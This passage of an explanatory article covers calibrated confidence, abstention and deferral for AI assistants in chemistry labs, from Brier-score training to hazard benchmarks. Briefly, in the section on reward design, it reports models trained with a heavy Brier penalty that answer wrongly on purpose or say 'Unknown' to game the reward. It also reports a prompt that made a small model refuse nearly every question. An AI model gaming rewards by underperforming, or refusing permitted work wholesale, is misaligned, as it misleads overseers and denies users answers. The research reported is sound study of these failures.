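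Suppose a suggested recipe really has a 60% chance of working.

| Stated confidence | Score if it works | Score if it fails | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.33 |
| 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.40 |

The truthful figure has the lowest average, and this holds for any true chance p, because the average score works out as:

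p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = (c − p)² + p(1 − p)

The term p(1 − p) doesn't depend on the stated confidence, and (c − p)² is zero only when c equals p. The squaring is essential because if the score were just the distance between c and y, a truthful 0.60 would average 0.48 and a claim of certainty would average 0.40, so training would teach the model to exaggerate its confidence.

### Rewards that teach a model to fail

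In reinforcement learning, a model tries many answers and training makes the well-rewarded ones more likely. Damani and colleagues gave 1 point for a correct answer and subtracted the Brier score. A model that states its true chance p of being correct then averages p − p(1 − p) = p² points, so it scores highest by giving the answer most likely to be correct and stating its confidence truthfully.

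Researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, after removing some of those paragraphs. Its calibration error was 0.03, compared with 0.37 for a model trained on correctness alone, and its accuracy was almost the same (62.1% against 63.0%).

Weighting the Brier penalty too heavily relative to the reward for correctness can let a model score higher on hard questions by answering wrongly on purpose. If the penalty counts double, the average reward becomes p − 2p(1 − p), which is negative whenever p is below 0.5. At p = 0.3 it is −0.12, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0.

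*On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) showed that this happens in practice. The table gives the accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on a similar set of questions with missing paragraphs.

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness minus Brier score | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
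| Correctness minus twice the Brier score | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Brier score only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With the doubled penalty, accuracy fell by about 15% on the easy questions but by more than half on the hard ones. Accuracy fell almost to zero on one set of mathematics problems and hardly changed on another. The theory can therefore be used to identify when a model has an incentive to fail, but not to predict whether it will. Some models learned to answer "Unknown" with zero confidence.

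A chemistry assistant trained this way would be most likely to decline to answer about undocumented reactions, where its chance of being right is usually below half. A chemist filling a plate with test reactions may still want a suggestion that is unlikely to work, as long as the assistant labels it as unlikely.

Tan and colleagues also designed rewards that punish overconfidence more than underconfidence, or the reverse, and the models' errors mostly shifted in the intended direction. A laboratory might prefer an assistant that errs toward caution, but the reward that encouraged the most caution also cut accuracy on the easy problems in one mathematics set from 53% to 33%.

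Researchers have not settled on one reward design. Under Damani and colleagues' reward, a correct answer with zero confidence gets no more than a wrong one with zero confidence. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026), which studies agents that use tools, warns that this overlap can destabilise training, and proposes giving every correct answer at least 1 point and every wrong answer at most 0. *RL-ARC* (2026) keeps the Brier penalty and also uses the confidence the model states while it is still reasoning. *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds rewards based on how many questions a model can answer within a set error rate, and reports that removing the Brier term then made little difference or helped.

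### Does trained calibration carry over?

Damani and colleagues also tested their model on six sets of questions from outside this training: two of trivia, two of mathematics, one of common sense, and GPQA, which has graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry. The results are averages over all six.

| Source of confidence | AUROC, familiar questions | AUROC, other questions | Calibration error, familiar | Calibration error, other |
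|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated, after training on correctness only | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Token probability | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| Probe | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.10 | 0.38 |
| Separate language model trained as a classifier | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| Stated, after training with the Brier score | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.03 | 0.21 |

Brier training gave the best results on the new questions. The trained model ranked answers almost as well as before, but its calibration error grew to seven times its former size. A stated 80% could then easily have meant a true 60%, or nearly 100%, since the calibration error doesn't show whether the model was overconfident or underconfident. In a new field, the order of such a model's answers is more reliable than the percentages attached to them.

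The probe's calibration error was a respectable 0.10 on the kind of question used to build it, but almost quadrupled on other kinds. Laboratories that test a predictor only on the first kind could miss such an increase.

Even this was a fairly easy test. The questions were new to the confidence training, but most concern documented facts or standard problems, not material at the edge of the training data. The average also doesn't show how the model did on science alone. A chemist would need to know how well confidence trained on documented reactions holds up on unpublished ones like those in *SciPredict*, where the ratings of models without confidence training were nearly useless, but nobody seems to have published that test.

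### Abstaining without abstention training

Developers can also train a model to say "I don't know" by itself. TruthRL, for example, gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for an error, which is the penalty rule with t = 0.5. But the training also fixes how often the model abstains. In *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) retrained models with three different rewards for abstaining, from −0.5 to 0.5. In eight of nine cases, the share of questions answered varied by less than five percentage points. A laboratory therefore could not have one such model abstain more often on questions about an expensive ligand and less often on questions about a cheap screen.

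Their alternative, TAPS, trains the model only to answer correctly. It then uses a separate confidence score to withhold every answer that scores below a threshold, which the user can change at any time. They tested it with three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on three sets of factual questions. Any model can reduce its errors by answering fewer questions, so they set the threshold so that TAPS answered as many questions as each method it was compared with.

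With a probe as the confidence score, TAPS's share of wrong answers was on average 1.5 percentage points lower than TruthRL's, and 8.1 and 9.4 points lower than those of two other methods that train models to abstain. The lead over TruthRL is not very reliable. TAPS won 17 of 27 comparisons, but its advantage came from the one reasoning model, and it did slightly worse on the other two models.

TruthRL outperformed an untrained model mainly because it had learned to answer better, and it had hardly improved at recognising when to withhold an answer. When TruthRL withheld an answer, the untrained model would have been wrong 84.3% of the time. Semantic entropy, applied to the untrained model, identified its errors just as well (84.6%).

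Training for accuracy improved it by 2.4 to 5.9 points but often weakened the model's own confidence signals, sometimes badly in the Llama model. Fitting a new probe after the training largely avoided this problem. A laboratory that switches to an updated model should therefore refit its predictor, which requires a new set of marked answers.

### Asking a model to abstain

A scientist who can't retrain a model can still change the prompt. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li et al., 2026) uses a prompt that asks the model to state its confidence, tells it the payoffs (1 point for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for abstaining), and gives it five principles, including not to make assumptions without evidence. With these payoffs, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only when the chance of being right is above 70%.

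The main test used PopQA, a set of factual questions that includes many about obscure subjects. After each abstention, the researchers made the model guess anyway, so they could see which answers it had withheld. The results for GPT-5 mini were:

| Prompt | Questions answered | Wrong among those answered |
|---|---|---|
| No special instructions | 97% | 53.3% |
| Say "I don't know" when uncertain | 29% | 22.0% |
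| I-CALM | 56% | 35.5% |

I-CALM withheld 64% of the answers that would have been wrong and 19% of those that would have been right. The simpler instruction withheld more than half of the answers that would have been right, and it made a small Llama model abstain on 99.8% of the questions. Wrong answers also decreased more for obscure subjects than for popular ones, which is encouraging for use on topics with few sources.

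The reported average gain over ranking answers by stated confidence is 28.7% on a measure of how well abstentions target errors. Most of that gain comes from the Llama model. For GPT-5 mini, withholding the same number of answers by stated confidence alone did slightly better, with 32.3% wrong.

The models did not follow the payoffs very closely either. GPT-5 mini was right on 64.5% of the questions it answered, which earned it an average of 0.29 points per answer, less than the 0.4 it would have earned by abstaining. In another experiment, the stated penalty for a wrong answer rose from 1 point to 100, so answering made sense only when the model was more than 99.4% confident, but the share of wrong answers stayed at about 42%. When abstaining instead earned 40 points, the model still gave about two thirds of the answers it would have got right, even though an answer could earn at most 1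 point.

Telling a model to "answer only if you are 90% sure" can make it more cautious, but the answers it gives won't necessarily be right 90% of the time.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction can guarantee that its ranges contain the true value at least a chosen percentage of the time, even if the model's own confidence is uninformative. Suppose a laboratory has measured the yields of 99 coupling reactions that the model has never seen. The model predicts each yield, and the laboratory lists the errors from smallest to largest. For 90% coverage, it takes the 90th error, because 0.9 × (99 + 1) = 90. If that error is 25 percentage points, a predicted yield of 70% for the next reaction becomes a range of 45% to 95%.

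The range will contain the measured yield at least 90% of the time if the new reaction is exchangeable with the other 99, meaning that nothing about it makes its error likely to be larger or smaller than theirs. Its error is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, and the range contains the measured yield in 90 of those places. The guarantee holds even if the model is poor, though the ranges will be wide.

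This condition fails at the edge of the training data. If all 99 reactions used documented rings, there is no reason to expect the error on the imidazopyridine to be of ordinary size. The best yield with benzamide at position 6 was 27%, far below a range of 45% to 95%, and the chemist could not have foreseen this from the calculation.

The guarantee also holds only on average. Like average calibration, it can hide failures on the few reactions that use undocumented rings, even when the earlier reactions included the same share of them.

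A laboratory can calibrate each type of reaction separately if it has measured cases of each type. It needs at least nine cases of a type to get a finite range with 90% coverage, and with only nine, the largest error among them determines the range's width. The plates that Sotnik and colleagues ran would supply far more than nine cases for the imidazopyridine, but a reaction with a fifth nitrogen partner would again fall outside the set.

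## How should an assistant choose between answering, testing and deferring?

An assistant's choice should depend on the consequences of being wrong as well as its confidence. A recipe with a 70% chance of working is worth trying in a spare well on a test plate, but probably not if it would use up a scarce starting material. Suppose for now that the assistant has a reliable estimate p of its chance of being right, whether from stated confidence, a probe or a record of past results.

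### Chow's rule

In 1970, C. K. Chow worked out when a pattern-recognition system should decline to classify something. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2023), in *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers*, give the rule in its general form. In the simplest version, a right answer costs nothing, a wrong answer costs 1 unit and declining costs c. Answering has an expected cost of 1 − p, so the system should answer when:

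1 − p < c, or p > 1 − c

If declining is a fifth as bad as making an error, the system should answer only when p, the probability that its answer is correct, is above 0.8. Kalai and colleagues proposed a penalty for wrong answers that gives the same threshold, t = 1 − c, where c is how bad declining is as a fraction of how bad an error is.

The rule does not need an exact probability. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that estimates of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision when the threshold is 0.8. An assistant's confidence can therefore be somewhat inaccurate without harm, as long as it stays on the correct side of the threshold.

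### Deferring to someone who can also be wrong

Chow's rule assigns a fixed loss to declining, but a chemist whose assistant declines still needs a protocol, and whoever supplies it will take time and may be wrong too. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, extended the rule to cover this and called the result learning to defer. Their example is a model that detects melanoma but is unreliable on tumours without pigment. Under Chow's rule, the model would pass those cases to a doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at recognising them, the patient is better off with the model's uncertain answer. Chow's rule is the special case of learning to defer in which the other party's expected loss is the same on every question.

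Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, proved that if asking is free, the model should defer whenever its chance of being right is no higher than the expert's. Their framework also allows a charge for asking. Let q be the expert's chance of being right and k the cost of asking, as a fraction of the cost of an error. Asking then has an expected cost of (1 − q) + k, so the assistant should defer when:

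p ≤ q − k

This formula expresses calibrated deference. All three quantities can vary between questions, and a system can learn q only from a record of the expert's past decisions.

Mozannar and Sontag also warn against training a model first and adding the deferral rule afterwards, because a model with limited capacity improves the combined performance of model and expert more when its training focuses on cases the expert finds hard. A laboratory that trains its own yield predictor might therefore gain most from data on the couplings whose yields its chemists predict badly.

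### A worked example in hours

Suppose a scientist asks for a protocol, and following a wrong one would waste 40 hours. An experienced colleague takes 2 hours to consult and is wrong 10% of the time. A small pilot experiment takes 5 hours and catches 95% of failures. The expected losses, in hours, are:

- Answer directly: 40(1 − p)
- Run the pilot: 5 + 0.05 × 40(1 − p) = 5 + 2(1 − p)
- Ask the expert: 2 + 0.10 × 40 = 6

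| Chance the assistant is right (p) | Answer directly | Run the pilot | Ask the expert | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 32 | 6.6 | 6 | Expert |
| 0.50 | 20 | 6 | 6 | Expert or pilot |
| 0.70 | 12 | 5.6 | 6 | Pilot |
| 0.90 | 4 | 5.2 | 6 | Answer |
| 0.95 | 2 | 5.1 | 6 | Answer |

The pilot and the expert are equally good options at p = 0.5. The pilot and the direct answer are equally good when 38(1 − p) = 5, or p ≈ 0.87. The assistant should therefore send the scientist to the expert when p is below 0.5, suggest the pilot when p is between 0.5 and 0.87, and answer directly when p is higher. If no pilot were possible, the deferral formula would apply with q = 0.9 and k = 2/40 = 0.05, and the assistant should answer directly when p is above 0.85.

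These sums leave out the time needed to find a replacement after a failure. A pilot that catches a bad protocol saves most of the 40 hours but doesn't supply a good one. Suppose finding a replacement takes another 6 hours. This adds 6(1 − p) to the loss from answering or piloting, and 0.6 to the loss from asking the expert. The threshold for answering directly stays at 0.87, but the pilot now beats the expert only when p is above 0.8. A pilot of a single recipe is therefore best for checking one that will probably work. If the recipe is unlikely to work, a plate of twenty is more useful because it can also find the replacement.

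With several candidates, the chemist also has to decide when to stop testing. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) analyses a simple case in which exactly one candidate works and each check multiplies the final reward by a factor γ. The best strategy is to keep checking the most likely candidate until one has a probability above γ, then commit to it. Suppose three ligands have chances of 50%, 30% and 20%, and each check reduces the reward by a tenth, so γ = 0.9. The chemist should test the 50% ligand first. If it fails, the chances of the others rise to 60% and 40%, both still below 90%, so another test is justified. In practice, several ligands may work, or none.

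Searching the literature is usually the easiest test to run. Ding and colleagues' rule is to search when the chance of being right afterwards, multiplied by γ, is at least p, where γ is the fraction of the reward left after searching and p is the chance of being right without searching. If a search would raise that chance to 80% but reduce the reward by 5%, the assistant should search whenever p is 0.76 or lower. For chemistry newer than the training cutoff, p will often be that low.

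### What a wrong estimate costs

Suppose the assistant believes that p is 0.9 when it is really 0.2, as with the undocumented rings in the earlier example of perfect average calibration. It answers directly, expecting to lose 4 hours. The true expected loss is 32 hours, compared with 6 for asking the expert, so the overconfidence adds 26 hours to the expected loss.

The opposite mistake wastes much less time. If the assistant estimates the probability at 0.2 when it is really 0.9, it sends the scientist to the expert, which takes 6 hours instead of 4.

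The pilot is the safest choice when p is unreliable, because its expected loss is between 5 and 7 hours whatever p is. A scientist who always ran the pilot would expect to lose at most 5 hours more than with the best choice, while one who always followed the assistant could expect to lose 34 more. A pilot is therefore a sensible default at the edge of the training data, even when the assistant reports a confidence above 0.87.

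Running a pilot for every question would still be wasteful. In the calibration example, 45 of 50 answers were right, and four of the five errors were on the five questions about undocumented rings. At 40 hours per error, acting on every answer would lose 200 hours, while running 50 pilots would take 260. Acting on the 45 answers about documented rings and asking the expert about the other five would take only 70 hours, 40 for the one remaining error and 30 for consulting the expert. To do this, the assistant only has to recognise which questions are about undocumented rings, without needing a precise p.

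*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule, which uses a single threshold, no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the probabilities contain errors. It proposed a separate threshold for each class. A laboratory could likewise set a higher threshold for answers about undocumented rings, or test every such answer before acting on it.

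Correcting the confidence figures can also help, but only where there are results to learn from. Ding and colleagues fitted a curve that converts a model's stated confidence into its observed success rate. This cut the calibration error on PopQA, the set of factual questions used to test I-CALM, from 0.618 to 0.029. They fitted the curve to questions from the same set, so the result does not show that it would work for a new ring.

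### Leaving the arithmetic to software

A model may also fail to apply the rule even when it is told the penalty for a wrong answer. In *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025) gave six models, all now old, multiple-choice questions and told them how answers would be scored. In one version, a right answer earned nothing and a wrong one lost a point, so refusing was always the best choice. The models refused only 6–42% of the time on graduate-level science questions. When the researchers removed the question and left only a gamble with the same scoring, the models refused 93–99% of the time.

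The models could evidently calculate whether answering was worth the risk, but often didn't when they also had to answer a question. They were sometimes too cautious as well. In one sample response, a model that was 95% confident judged the risk too great because a wrong answer lost 8 points and a right one earned 1. At that confidence, answering was worth 0.95 − 0.05 × 8 = 0.55 points on average, and refusing was worth nothing.

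Wu and colleagues then used separate prompts for answering the question, estimating confidence and making the decision. With the same payoffs of 1 and −8, the average score on the science questions rose from −3.47 to −1.31, which is still below the 0 that refusing every question would have scored. Overconfidence is a likely reason for the remaining loss.

Ding and colleagues also separate the estimate from the decision. They report that even a small 8-billion-parameter model could follow the best strategy in the puzzle about candidates when it had the probabilities. On more realistic tasks, reinforcement learning alone did not teach agents to make the trade-off well. The simplest arrangement for a laboratory is to get p from the best available source and compare the losses with a few lines of ordinary code. The scientist can then see and change the assumed losses.

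### When nobody knows the costs

*Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) objects that people usually don't know the costs. This matters in the worked example, where changing only the cost of a wrong protocol shifts the thresholds considerably.

| Cost of a wrong protocol | Ask the expert | Run the pilot | Answer directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 hours | p below 0.80 | Never | p above 0.80 |
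| 40 hours | p below 0.50 | p from 0.50 to 0.87 | p above 0.87 |
| 80 hours | Never | p below 0.93 | p above 0.93 |

If the 40-hour figure is halved, the pilot is never the best choice, and if it is doubled, the expert never is. Choosing the wrong one of these two matters little, because at 40 hours they never differ by more than an hour. Answering directly when p is low loses more time, and it is not the best choice there in any of the three rows.

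Sometimes the costs are not even in the same units. A laboratory may find it hard to weigh an hour of a colleague's time against the last 20 milligrams of a compound. Franc and colleagues describe two alternatives that avoid setting a price on abstention. Both use the following quantities:

coverage = answers given / questions asked

selective risk = wrong answers given / answers given

The invented set of 100 reaction recipes in three confidence bins shows how the two are related.

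| Recipes the assistant gives | Coverage | Wrong | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 39 of 100 | 39% |
| Confidence of 0.60 or more | 80% | 25 of 80 | 31% |
| Confidence of 0.90 only | 50% | 10 of 50 | 20% |

A laboratory can set a maximum selective risk and have the assistant answer as many questions as possible within it, or fix the coverage and minimise the errors. Franc and colleagues proved that both approaches lead to a rule like Chow's, a threshold on the risk of error, sometimes with a random choice at the threshold. For a maximum risk of 25%, for instance, the assistant would give all 50 recipes in the top bin and a random ten of the 30 in the middle one. On average, 15 of those 60 would be wrong.

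Setting the confidence threshold from errors the laboratory has measured directly removes the need for good calibration, but the assistant still needs good discrimination. The threshold is reliable only for questions like the measured ones, and selective risk counts a ruined batch and a wasted afternoon as one error each.

### Checking a claim condition by condition

*Knowing When Not to Answer* (Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban, February 2026) uses selective risk and coverage to test a system that checks scientific claims. A language model breaks each claim into conditions, typically two to four, and marks the critical ones. A separate model then scores how strongly each sentence of the evidence supports or contradicts each condition.

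The system rejects a claim if the evidence contradicts any of its critical conditions, and accepts the claim if the evidence supports all of them. Otherwise it returns "not enough information". Its confidence is the largest gap between support and contradiction for any single critical condition, and it abstains if that confidence is below a threshold.

The researchers tested six language models, including GPT-5.2, on two datasets. SciFact contains scientific claims with selected evidence, and PubMedQA contains yes, no or maybe questions about biomedical abstracts. The ranges cover all six models.

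| Test | Error at full coverage | Error at 80% coverage |
|---|---|---|
| SciFact | 60–61% | 50–51% |
| PubMedQA | 44–65% | 46–66% |

In tests by Abdaljalil and colleagues, withholding the least confident fifth of the answers reduced the error on SciFact by about ten percentage points. On PubMedQA, it slightly increased the error for every model, because the withheld answers were right more often than the ones the system gave. These results only partly support the researchers' conclusion that abstention matters more for reliability than the choice of model. They report larger reductions in error when the system withholds more answers, but a scientist would then get far fewer answers.

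The SciFact result is also narrow. A version of the system that skipped the evidence check and fell back on a noncommittal verdict scored 100%, and one that had to give a definite verdict scored 0%, so every claim in the test seems to have had "not enough information" as its recorded answer. The test shows that the system noticed missing evidence about 40% of the time, but not how often it would hold back when the evidence was sufficient.

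Breaking questions into conditions did not help on PubMedQA either. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 35% to 55% when the system treated each question as a single condition. A likely reason is that with more conditions, the evidence checker is more likely to report a contradiction that isn't there. If it does so for 10% of conditions, a claim with four critical conditions has a 34% chance of being wrongly rejected (1 − 0.9⁴).

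The idea could still suit a chemistry assistant, but with a different confidence score. Suppose a recipe depends on two conditions. XantPhos must work for joining amides to aromatic bromides, which is well documented, and it must work on the imidazopyridine with the bromine at position 6, for which there is no published evidence. The system bases its confidence score on the strongest evidence, so the literature on XantPhos would produce a high score. The PubMedQA version would answer "yes", because it needs only one supported critical condition and no contradictions. The researchers mention an alternative score based on the weakest condition. That score would be low here, which would alert the chemist to the lack of evidence for the imidazopyridine.

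### Spending scarce expert time

A laboratory's most experienced chemist can't review every answer, so an assistant has to choose which ones to send. *Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) derives the policy that asks for help as rarely as possible while missing no more than a set share of the cases where help would have improved the result. Under that policy, the assistant asks when the chance that help would improve the result is above a threshold. Low confidence alone is not enough reason to ask, because the chemist may not know the answer either.

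Take two protocols that nobody can test cheaply, with the same costs as before. Protocol A is unlike anything the expert has done, and protocol B is close to the expert's own work.

| Protocol | Assistant right | Expert right | Loss without the expert | Loss with the expert | Hours saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 20% | 36 | 34 | 2 |
| B | 60% | 90% | 16 | 6 | 10 |

The assistant is much less sure about A, but asking about B saves five times as many hours.

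An expert error rate of 10% may also be optimistic for work without precedent. The experts in *SciPredict* predicted 20% of the experimental results correctly, although recommending a protocol is a different task. In the worked example, when p is 0.2, asking the expert is better than running the pilot only if the expert is wrong less than 11.5% of the time. If the laboratory has no record of how often its expert answers such questions correctly, the pilot is the safer choice.

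Kiyani and colleagues tested their approach with three models on medical diagnosis, questions about tables, household planning and mathematics. In all 12 combinations of model and task, the models asked for help less often when a score adjusted using feedback determined when to ask than when they decided for themselves, and they failed to ask for needed help at about the same rate. Using the models' own confidence instead was sometimes better than letting them decide and sometimes much worse. The researchers assumed that every request is equally burdensome and that only one kind of help is available, which is rarely true in a laboratory.

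The method sometimes requests help at random on cases it would otherwise handle alone, because getting help is the only way to find out whether it would have been useful. A laboratory could similarly run an occasional pilot on a protocol the assistant is sure about. Without these pilots, the laboratory will first learn that p is wrong when a 40-hour run fails.

*Risk Is Not Review Value* (Park, Kim and colleagues, September 2026) compares two ways to choose which answers to review when the number of reviews is fixed. The researchers built 720 answers from financial tables and scientific claims, made half of them wrong, and allowed 144 to be reviewed. One queue ranked answers by their risk of being wrong. The other ranked them by that risk multiplied by how easily a reviewer could correct the error and how much it mattered, with the time per review held constant.

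For example, the researchers gave an incorrect number a score of 1.00 for ease of correction and 1 for impact, and gave a claim that overstated its scope 0.09 for ease of correction and 2 for impact. If the number has a 60% chance of being wrong, its review value is 0.6 × 1.00 × 1 = 0.60. If the overstated claim has a 90% chance, its value is only 0.9 × 0.09 × 2 ≈ 0.16, so the number is reviewed first even though it is less likely to be wrong.

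| Ranking | Wrong answers left unreviewed | Correctable errors caught | Wrong answers left after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| By risk | 60.5% | About 43 | 88.1% |
| By review value | 60.0% | About 102 | 71.6% |

There were 360 wrong answers but only 144 reviews, so at least 60% of the errors had to go unreviewed. Both queues caught about as many errors as possible within that limit, but the second caught more than twice as many that the reviewer could correct from the available evidence.

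The size of this advantage depends on the researchers' choices. They inserted the errors themselves and set the scores for correction and impact by hand. When they raised the inputs to the correction score by 0.2, the advantage disappeared. The queue based on review value also left more of the serious errors unreviewed. In the run that the researchers break down by type, it selected none of the 60 claims that overstated their scope. An assistant makes much the same error when it applies a result from documented rings to an undocumented one.

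The study also doesn't count it as a benefit when a reviewer stops an answer that can't be corrected from the evidence. In a laboratory, that may be the most valuable thing an expert does. A chemist who says only "don't run this" saves 40 hours if the protocol was wrong, so a laboratory should rank protocols by the hours a review is likely to save, even if the reviewer has nothing better to suggest.

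## When should an assistant refuse to extrapolate?

Chemists who predict toxicity from molecular structure have had a formal way to approach this question for more than twenty years. Their models, known as QSARs (quantitative structure–activity relationships), fit a formula to tested chemicals, and regulators can use it to estimate the toxicity of untested ones. The OECD's *Principles for the Validation, for Regulatory Purposes, of (Quantitative) Structure-Activity Relationship Models* (2004), agreed by its member countries, list a defined applicability domain among the information that should accompany such a model. This domain is the range of cases for which users can rely on the model's outputs.

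The OECD's 2007 guidance illustrates the idea with alcohols. Suppose a chemist knows the narcotic effects of ethanol, propanol, butanol, hexanol and heptanol, and finds that they follow a straight line when plotted against molecular weight. Pentanol falls between butanol and hexanol, so it is inside the domain. Methanol is lighter than all of these and octanol is heavier, so both are outside it, even though they belong to the same family. Such trends can break down. In one series of aldehydes, the link between toxicity and fat solubility failed above ten carbon atoms, where the chemicals began to act by a different mechanism.

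### Measuring distance from the training set

Most models use several descriptors, which are numbers that describe a molecule, such as its weight. A common way to tell whether a new chemical is too unusual is to calculate its leverage, which grows with its distance from the centre of the training set:

h = xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x

X is a table with one row of descriptors for each training chemical, and x is the same list of numbers for the new one. Each row begins with a 1, for the constant term in the model's formula. The usual warning limit is:

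h* = 3p/n

Here n is the number of training chemicals and p is the number of descriptors plus one. The average leverage in the training set is p/n, so the limit is three times the average. Some papers, such as *Probing the origins of human acetylcholinesterase inhibition via QSAR modeling*, define p as the number of descriptors alone and write the limit as 3(p + 1)/n, which gives the same number.

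Here is an invented example with 30 training chemicals and two descriptors, molecular weight (a) and fat solubility (b). Both are in standard deviations from the training average, and both range from −2 to 2 in the training set. Heavier molecules tend to be more fat-soluble, with a correlation of 0.8. The limit is 3 × 3/30 = 0.30, and the formula for leverage simplifies to:

h = 1/30 + (a² − 1.6ab + b²)/10.8

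| New chemical | a | b | Leverage | Inside the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to average | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.04 | Yes |
| Heavy and fat-soluble | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.12 | Yes |
| Heavy but not fat-soluble | 1.5 | −1.5 | 0.78 | No |
| Heavier and more fat-soluble than any training chemical | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0.37 | No |

The third chemical has an ordinary weight and an ordinary fat solubility, so it would pass a check of each descriptor's range. But no molecule in the training set combines the two.

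Although high leverage is a good reason to doubt a prediction, low leverage is only weak evidence that it can be trusted. The OECD warns that a chemical can have low leverage and still lie outside the domain, for instance because it contains a toxic group of atoms that no training chemical has. Leverage is calculated only from the descriptors, so chemicals with similar descriptors have similar leverage even if they react differently. The six bromo-imidazopyridines have identical molecular weights and probably very similar fat solubilities. They would therefore have almost the same leverage in a model with these two descriptors, even though they behaved very differently in the coupling with benzamide.

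The domain in which an assistant should extrapolate also has no natural boundary. Narrowing it makes the predictions inside it more reliable but gives the user fewer of them, which is the same trade-off as between selective risk and coverage.

### What could stand in for a boundary

A general language model has no table X. Publishing the training text, which developers usually keep private, would not provide one, because a question in ordinary language has no fixed list of descriptors. How close a question is to the training data also depends on what the scientist wants to know. The imidazopyridine, for instance, is familiar as a ring but not in palladium couplings.

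The OECD's *(Q)SAR Assessment Framework* (2023) is meant to apply to structure–activity models built with any technique. If a company submitted a toxicity prediction from a general language model, a regulator would presumably ask for the model's applicability domain, which the company would be unable to provide.

An assistant could instead search for precedents for each part of a request, much as some toxicity programs split a molecule into fragments and warn if any fragment is missing from the training set. Before Sotnik and colleagues tested the imidazopyridine, such a search would have found many couplings on other rings but none at this ring's bromine. The search for the full combination matters most, because a request can combine familiar parts in a new way. A search can miss a precedent, as the A-Lab's team found with its disordered oxides, but the scientist can repeat the search and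 see where precedents are lacking.

For a numerical prediction, the assistant could instead call a specialised model with a defined applicability domain and report whether the molecule falls inside that domain. A laboratory with a few hundred measured reactions could also calculate leverage from its own data. Neither method would reliably detect a change of mechanism, which the 2007 guidance leaves largely to expert judgement.

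Under the OECD's 2023 framework, regulators should normally disregard a toxicity prediction for a substance that is clearly outside the model's domain. They can make an exception when there is a valid justification, such as when nobody can test the substance and the regulator still needs a number. Cases near the boundary depend on other evidence of reliability, such as how well the model did on similar substances.

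### When refusing is the best response

An assistant should refuse to extrapolate when a mistake could do lasting harm, there is no easy and safe way to test the answer, and nobody with relevant experience is available. If one of these conditions is missing, there is usually a better option than refusing. The scientist can run the test or ask the expert, and if a mistake would only waste an afternoon, the assistant can answer and say that it is extrapolating. A small trial does not count as a safe test if it could injure someone.

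An assistant should also refuse only if refusing would prevent the harm. Suppose a compound with no toxicity data has already spilled, and the people cleaning it up must choose protective equipment. They will choose something whether or not the assistant answers, so a rough estimate that errs toward overstating the danger is more useful than a refusal. This is much like the OECD's exception. If a scientist can choose not to run an experiment, the same lack of data becomes a reason to refuse.

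Confidence scores are of little help with severe hazards. Suppose a refusal sets a project back by 20 hours, and an accident would be as bad as losing 20,000 hours. By the threshold rule, the assistant should answer only if its advice has a more than 99.9% chance of being safe. To show with 95% confidence that such advice is wrong less than 0.1% of the time, a laboratory would need about 3,000 answers in a row without an error, and it may have fewer than three for questions at the edge of the training data. The assistant therefore has to recognise the kind of question where an error would be disastrous, and refuse to extrapolate even when it seems confident.

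### Do models recognise laboratory hazards?

Models were still much worse at this than trained people in early 2026. In *LABSHIELD*, Sun, Chi and colleagues (2026) tested 33 models on 164 laboratory tasks, using pictures from a robot's cameras at a workbench, a fume hood and a sink. They sorted the tasks into four levels of danger. A robot may carry out harmless tasks by itself and should check its work on low-risk ones. At the third level it should stop and alert a person, and at the fourth it should refuse.

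In the open-ended part of the test, the models had to identify what was unsafe, explain the hazard and plan what to do. People with relevant training scored 87.3 out of 100, while the best model, GPT-5.2, scored 53.7. On tasks at the two most dangerous levels, GPT-5.2 underestimated the danger 32.9% of the time, compared with 5.5% for the people.

Multiple-choice tests would have hidden much of this. GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet both got 73.2% of the multiple-choice questions right, but their open-ended scores were 41.7 and 51.2. Choosing a hazard from a list is easier than noticing one that nobody has mentioned, and a scientist who already suspects a hazard needs the assistant's warning less.

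The overall gap probably exaggerates the difference, because part of the score depends on matching the annotators' categories, so a model can lose points for describing the right hazard differently. GPT-4o also graded some of the answers, and developers have since released stronger models. These limitations don't explain the underestimated dangers as easily. Some failures were visual, since the models tended to overlook transparent glassware. An assistant that only reads text can't make that mistake, but its only information about the bench is what the scientist types.

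When Sun and colleagues removed the explicit safety standards from two models' prompts, the models' safety scores fell substantially. A laboratory should therefore state its safety rules in the prompt rather than assume that an assistant will apply them unprompted.

The figures for the most dangerous tasks are incomplete, because a system that stopped every task would never underestimate a danger but would be useless.

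### Holding back on nearly everything

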